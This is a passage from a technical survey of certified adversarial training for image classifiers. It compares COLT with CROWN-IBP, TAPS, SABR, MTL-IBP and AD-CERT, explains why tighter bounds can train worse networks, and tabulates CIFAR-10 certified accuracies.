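None of these comparisons isolates the training method. The CROWN-IBP network has 17.2 million parameters, about eight times as many as COLT's. This makes COLT's lead at 2/255 more impressive, and it may explain part of COLT's deficit at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues think their related method would be more competitive at that radius with a larger network, but they did not test this. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) expect larger networks to help little in bound-based training, which would make size a weaker explanation for the deficit.

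Network size also complicates comparisons of training compute. CROWN-IBP took about 25 hours to train on four GPUs, while COLT took 8.5 to 48 hours on one, but each CROWN-IBP update processed a much larger network.

Zhang and colleagues certified their networks with bounds that take little compute, whereas COLT used mixed-integer programming in 2020 and branch and bound in 2022. This difference in verifiers cannot explain COLT's lead at 2/255. CROWN-IBP's accuracy under attack was below 60% under every κ setting, so even a perfect verifier would have certified less than COLT's original 60.5%.

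At 8/255, the same check favors CROWN-IBP. COLT's accuracy under attack in the rerun was 31.68%, lower than the 33.06% that CROWN-IBP certified with κ = 0. The COLT networks were less robust, so better verification could not have closed the gap.

Tuning is harder to rule out. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found in *CTBench* that researchers often compare certified-training methods under different schedules and with poorly tuned settings. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues reported performance gains in IBP-based training, and they retrained IBP and CROWN-IBP with the best published settings to check that the gains did not come from their different code. De Palma and colleagues say that tuning directly on the test images was common in this field, which probably makes many published figures slightly too high. Random variation is a smaller concern because the lead at 2/255 was more than six points, and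 the rerun varied by a fraction of a point.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

COLT trains with zonotopes because they are tighter than boxes. But at large radii, training directly on a tighter bound usually gives worse certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training and tested it by training the same networks with five relaxations.

They measured tightness on a normally trained classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation radius, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation. They then trained new networks on each relaxation's bound and certified them with the same relaxation.

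| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound alone | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hBox relaxation uses boxes only at unstable ReLUs and is provably tighter than IBP, but training with it still produced worse networks. The zonotope relaxation here has the same band around each unstable ReLU as the one in COLT.

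For any fixed weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images as a looser one, so the best possible weights under the tighter relaxation are at least as good. The problem must therefore be in the search for those weights, not in tightness itself. Jovanović and colleagues trace it to two properties of how the bounds change with the weights, which they call continuity and sensitivity.

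A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. CROWN's bound is discontinuous because CROWN switches between two lower lines for the ReLU. Suppose a neuron receives z = x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1, and the network outputs ReLU(z) + 1. For any w near 0, the true minimum output is 1. CROWN gets this bound when w is slightly negative, because it uses the line 0, but when w is slightly positive it uses the line z and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump, so a gradient descent step can cross it and make the bound much worse.

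Zonotope bounds are continuous, but they are highly sensitive to the weights. The slope of the band, u/(u − l), is itself a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add many such ratios. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and worked out how complicated the final bound can become as a function of δ. With IBP it is piecewise linear. With zonotopes it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach

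$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1},$$

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of ReLU-and-affine blocks after the first. For 100 neurons per layer and two such blocks, that is 18 million. This is a worst case, but their plots of real networks also show a highly irregular loss, with many places where gradient descent can get stuck.

Zhang and colleagues had suggested a related explanation. When they trained a digit classifier with Wong and Kolter's method, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then began to shrink as the radius increased, which they took as a sign of excessive regularisation. They also noted that IBP's bound calculation is much like an ordinary ReLU network, which gradient descent handles well. The two explanations are compatible, because an optimiser that cannot find a better way to tighten a complicated bound can easily shrink the weights instead.

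The account of Jovanović and colleagues fits their results but doesn't predict how much each property matters. When they tried to repair the relaxations, improving one property often damaged another, and they never beat IBP. They also tested only large perturbations. At 2/255, tight bounds do help in training, as the success of CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1 shows.

### What this implies for COLT

COLT avoids most of the difficulty by using a tight relaxation without minimising its bound. The weight gradient stops at the attacked layer, so it never passes through the complicated ratios.

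The penalty on unstable ReLUs uses zonotope bounds, but only those of the next layer. Because all earlier layers are frozen, these bounds are piecewise linear in the weights being trained, as IBP's are. Jovanović and colleagues therefore list COLT's search for counterexamples as one promising way to benefit from existing relaxations.

Freezing the layers may also explain why COLT does worse at 8/255. A larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable and widens the band around each one, so the zonotope contains more points that no input can reach. COLT cannot adjust the frozen layers to shrink the zonotope, whereas IBP and CROWN-IBP can adjust every layer until training ends. This matters less at 2/255, where the zonotopes are tighter. The explanation fits the figures, but testing it would require training the same network with all three methods at both radii.

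The reversal also occurs outside COLT. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) compares ordinary adversarial training with certified training on CIFAR-10 at several radii. It reports that adversarial training had the lowest error on both unaltered and perturbed images, except at 8/255, where a fast version of IBP had slightly lower error on perturbed ones.

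## How later certified training methods compare

After 2020, researchers kept COLT's combination of an attack and a relaxation but dropped its zonotopes, its stages and its frozen layers. The main later methods use IBP boxes, which are looser than zonotopes but easier to train with. They differ in where they run the attack and in how much of the training signal comes from the boxes. As with COLT, a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

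### Latent attacks without frozen layers

TAPS is the closest relative of COLT. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, split the network at a chosen layer. IBP encloses the outputs of the first part in a box [l, u], and PGD searches that box for points that the second part, g, misclassifies. A separate attack for each wrong class i tries to raise its score above that of the correct class y, and the loss combines the results:

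$$L_{\text{TAPS}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} \exp\big(\max_{z \in [l,u]} [g_i(z) - g_y(z)]\big)\Big).$$

PGD finds latent adversarial examples here, as in COLT, but TAPS also trains the layers before the attack. For that it needs a gradient from the attacked point back to the bounds, and the result of a PGD search has no well-defined derivative with respect to the box it searched. TAPS therefore supplies an artificial derivative, called a gradient connector. If the attack leaves neuron i at the value z, the derivative with respect to the neuron's lower bound is

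$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial l_i} = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{z_i - l_i}{c\,(u_i - l_i)}\Big), \qquad c = \tfrac12,$$

and the rule for the upper bound is its mirror image. The derivative is 1 when the attack ends on the lower bound and falls to 0 at the middle of the range. Backpropagation then continues through the IBP bounds into the first part of the network, so training can pull in whichever side of the box the attack exploited.

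In the earlier worked example, the box allows each hidden neuron to range over [0, 2], and the attack ends at (2, 2). Both values lie on upper bounds, so the full gradient reaches those bounds and the weights that produced them. COLT could change only w. (TAPS's loss is no tighter than IBP's in this example, because only a linear function follows the box. It helps when the second part contains ReLUs.)

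Training with latent attacks alone did not produce networks that could be certified well, so TAPS multiplies its latent attack loss by the IBP loss. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, this product gave 93.62% certified accuracy, IBP alone gave 93.15%, and the latent attack loss alone gave 17.50%. The last figure covers only the images that the verifier finished checking in two days, but 94.5% of them withstood attack, so most of the robustness was probably real but the verifier could not prove it. This result supports Fan and Li's objection to latent attacks better than their own experiments did, but it does not test COLT directly, since COLT has its own penalty on unstable ReLUs.

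Mao and colleagues also write that COLT never trains its early layers for precise bounds. This is slightly overstated, because COLT's penalty encourages precise bounds one layer at a time.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS reached 75.09% standard and 61.56% certified accuracy. Its standard accuracy was about three points below COLT's, possibly because COLT's zonotopes are tighter. At 8/255, TAPS certified 35.10%, compared with COLT's 27.5%. The best place to split the network depended on the radius. At 2/255, certified accuracy kept rising as the attacked part grew to several ReLU layers, but at 8/255 it was highest with only one. Training nearly the whole network on bounds therefore helped at the larger radius, but COLT can't do this because it freezes layers.

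### The penalty without latent attacks

IBP-R, the method that De Palma and colleagues compared with COLT in their rerun, keeps the penalty on unstable ReLUs and drops the latent attacks. After a warm-up, its loss is

$$\max_{x' \in B_{\alpha\varepsilon}(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{j}\sum_i [-l_{j,i}]_+[u_{j,i}]_+ + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1.$$

The attack runs on images, in a ball 1.6 to 2.1 times as wide as the one to be certified. The penalty covers every layer at once and uses IBP bounds. All the weights train together. The method is much like COLT's stage 0 with a wider ball and a penalty on the whole network.

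At 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19% standard and 61.97% certified accuracy, matching the COLT rerun to within the variation between seeds. Training took 2.6 hours, less than a third of COLT's time. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 27.87%, slightly below COLT's, and training took 57% as long. A variant that drops the penalty whenever the attack on an image succeeds raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 52.74% but slightly lowered certified accuracy.

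The comparison with IBP-R is the best-controlled one between COLT and a later method because both used the same networks and verifier, although De Palma and colleagues tuned IBP-R on the test images and ran COLT with its original settings. In COLT's 2020 rerun, the stages after stage 0 added about 20 points of certified accuracy. IBP-R reaches the same level without those stages, so latent attacks are not necessary for COLT's results on these networks. They may still have contributed in COLT itself, where the penalty is narrower and the training radius smaller.

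### A small box around an attack

COLT builds a relaxation and then attacks inside it. SABR, from Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, reverses the order:

1. It runs PGD on the image to find a point with high loss.
2. It moves that point inwards, if necessary, so that a box of radius τ = λε around it fits inside the original ball.
3. It propagates only this small box with IBP and trains on the resulting loss.

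In one line, with x* as the adjusted point,

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L_{\text{IBP}}(x^*, y;\ \tau), \qquad \tau = \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The method is IBP training at λ = 1 and becomes PGD training as λ approaches 0. For one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the box had a twentieth of the full radius.

In the worked example, the worst inputs have x₁ = 1. With λ = 0.2, SABR moves such a point to x₁ = 0.8 and bounds only the inputs within 0.2 of it. IBP then bounds h₁ + h₂ above by 2.4, compared with 4 for the full box. The true maximum is 2. At w = 1, the worst margin in training is 0.1 instead of −1.5, so there is much less pressure to shrink w.

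The saving is larger in deep networks. Müller and colleagues found that most affine layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100. They also proved that the average width of a ReLU's output grows more than proportionally with the width of its input when negative inputs are more common than positive ones. A smaller starting box therefore loses much less precision by the last layer.

At radius 2/255, interval bounds left 3.67% of the ReLUs unstable in a SABR network, compared with 65.5% in a PGD-trained network and 1.18% in an IBP network. SABR reached 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 52.38% and 35.13% at 8/255. It did well at both radii, whereas COLT had been strong only at 2/255 and IBP only at 8/255.

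STAPS combines SABR and TAPS. It passes SABR's small box through the first part of the network and attacks the second part as TAPS does. It reached 79.76% and 62.98% at 2/255.

### Weighted sums of two losses

The simplest descendants keep an attack on images and an IBP loss and add the two together. AdvIBP, by Fan and Li, minimises

$$\kappa_1 L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \kappa_2 L_{\text{IBP}}(x, y),$$

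where a single-step attack produces the first term. Fan and Li argued that fixed weights make sense only when the two losses do not compete, which is rare, so AdvIBP recomputes the weights during training. When the two gradients broadly agree, it steps in the direction that bisects the angle between them. When they conflict, it follows one and removes the part that would raise the other loss. The adversarial gradient takes priority if the attack was strong, and the IBP gradient if it was weak. The weights come from running averages of past gradients, because weights computed from the current batch would bias the step. AdvIBP certified 33.43% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

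MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others published in 2024, uses a fixed weight after all:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

At 2/255 it also attacks over a larger radius than it certifies, as COLT and IBP-R do. Its original results were 80.11% standard and 63.24% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.35% and 35.44% at 8/255. Elaborate balancing therefore seems unnecessary, although these figures and AdvIBP's come from separate experiments.

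In 2026, AD-CERT changed the adversarial term. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network with PGD. A second network of the same design, the student, then learns to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

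The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With ordinary labels, the adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others, so no finite scores minimize it. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.9 and another class 0.05, the ideal gap between their scores is log 18, or about 2.9.

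AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, and 53.69% standard and 35.84% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its students' standard accuracy was still about 9 points below their teachers' at 2/255 and about 20 points below at 8/255.

AD-CERT's closest competitor, CC-DIST, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead. At 2/255, CC-DIST's published standard accuracy (81.55%) is higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy (64.60%) is slightly lower. When Melis and colleagues retrained it with AD-CERT's teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%. They acknowledge that more tuning might close some of that gap, which seems likely given the published result.

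### Retuning the older methods

To compare the methods fairly, Mao and colleagues reimplemented six of them in one library, CTBench, tuned each one, and certified all the networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales neurons' values using averages over a batch of images.

Older methods gained the most. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99% and MTL-IBP's from 63.24% to 64.41%, so MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, its lead fell from 0.5 points to 0.1. CTBench partly explains why the lead is larger at 2/255. At that radius, the networks with the loosest boxes had the highest certified accuracy, so methods that rely less on boxes have an advantage. There was no such clear pattern at 8/255.

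Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing one network per method is misleading, even when the methods are well tuned. Each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a difference between two networks may only reflect different trade-offs. They therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with an automated search that tried 300 configurations for each method and radius, varying the learning rate, training schedule, training radius, attack settings and loss weights together. Certifying every network exactly would have taken too long, so the search used fast incomplete verifiers. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, on a selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

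At 2/255, SABR reached 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 79.87% and 64.54%. They are the only two methods on the combined front at this radius. CROWN-IBP improved far more on its original results than either of them, gaining about 5 points of standard and 7 of certified accuracy to reach 76.33% and 60.94%. Part of the gain came from restoring the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss, which later work had abandoned. The search also settled on a high weight for CROWN-IBP's tighter bound at 2/255 and a weight near zero at 8/255, much as Zhang and colleagues had originally set it. Plain IBP reached 71.40% and 55.54%.

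At 8/255 all four methods certified close to 35% and appear on the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Their conclusion applies to IBP-based training of ReLU networks. SortNet, which uses a different kind of neuron whose output can change no more than its input does, certified 40.39% at 8/255 with 54.84% standard accuracy. It was much weaker at 2/255, where it certified 56.94%.

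AD-CERT's lead is also smaller against the retuned figures. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the CTBench results, where the best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 64.41%. Compared with the retuned MTL-IBP, AD-CERT has 0.54 points more certified accuracy and 0.66 points less standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because results varied by about that much between training seeds. SABR has one point less certified accuracy than AD-CERT but almost three points more standard accuracy.

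### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set to keep their results comparable with earlier work, a practice they call clearly problematic. When someone tries 300 configurations and keeps those that do best on the same 10,000 images, some are selected because of luck on those images. The certificates remain valid, but the percentage overstates how often the network would be provably robust on new images.

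To test the effect, they repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test set only at the end. At 2/255, every front from this search was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 nearly all the results were worse. They conclude that published results are substantially inflated. The evidence for inflation is convincing, but its size is less certain, since setting images aside for tuning may also have left fewer for training. Their own headline figures, including SABR's 81.96% and 64.11%, are inflated too.

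### COLT beside the later methods

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, with a separately trained network for each radius. CNN7, the seven-layer network that became the standard choice, has about eight times as many weights as the networks used for COLT and IBP-R.

| Method | Results from | Network | Verifier | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT, 2020 | Balunović and Vechev | 4–5 layers | mixed-integer programming | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 |
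| COLT, rerun | De Palma and colleagues | 4–5 layers | OVAL branch and bound | 78.37 / 61.88 | 51.94 / 28.73 |
| IBP-R | De Palma and colleagues | 4–5 layers | OVAL branch and bound | 78.19 / 61.97 | 51.43 / 27.87 |
| TAPS | Mao and colleagues, CTBench | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 |
| STAPS | Mao and colleagues, CTBench | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 71.40 / 55.54 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
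| CROWN-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

Neither CTBench nor the 2026 study included COLT, so the comparison between COLT and the methods on CNN7 is not controlled. The later networks are much larger, and the retuned ones come from a search over hundreds of configurations, which was never done for COLT. COLT might do better with a larger network and a similar search, but its stages would make that search take a lot of computation.

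In 2020, COLT led CROWN-IBP by 6.5 points in certified accuracy, a gap that retuning CROWN-IBP has since about closed. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy is now 0.4 points above COLT's original result and 0.9 points below the rerun, though its standard accuracy is still about two points lower. Much of COLT's lead in 2020 may therefore have come from how well each method was tuned and verified, although CROWN-IBP needed a far larger network to catch up.

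At 2/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is only 3.2 points above the COLT rerun, after six years of work and with those larger networks. At 8/255, every later method except IBP-R beats COLT by five to eight points.
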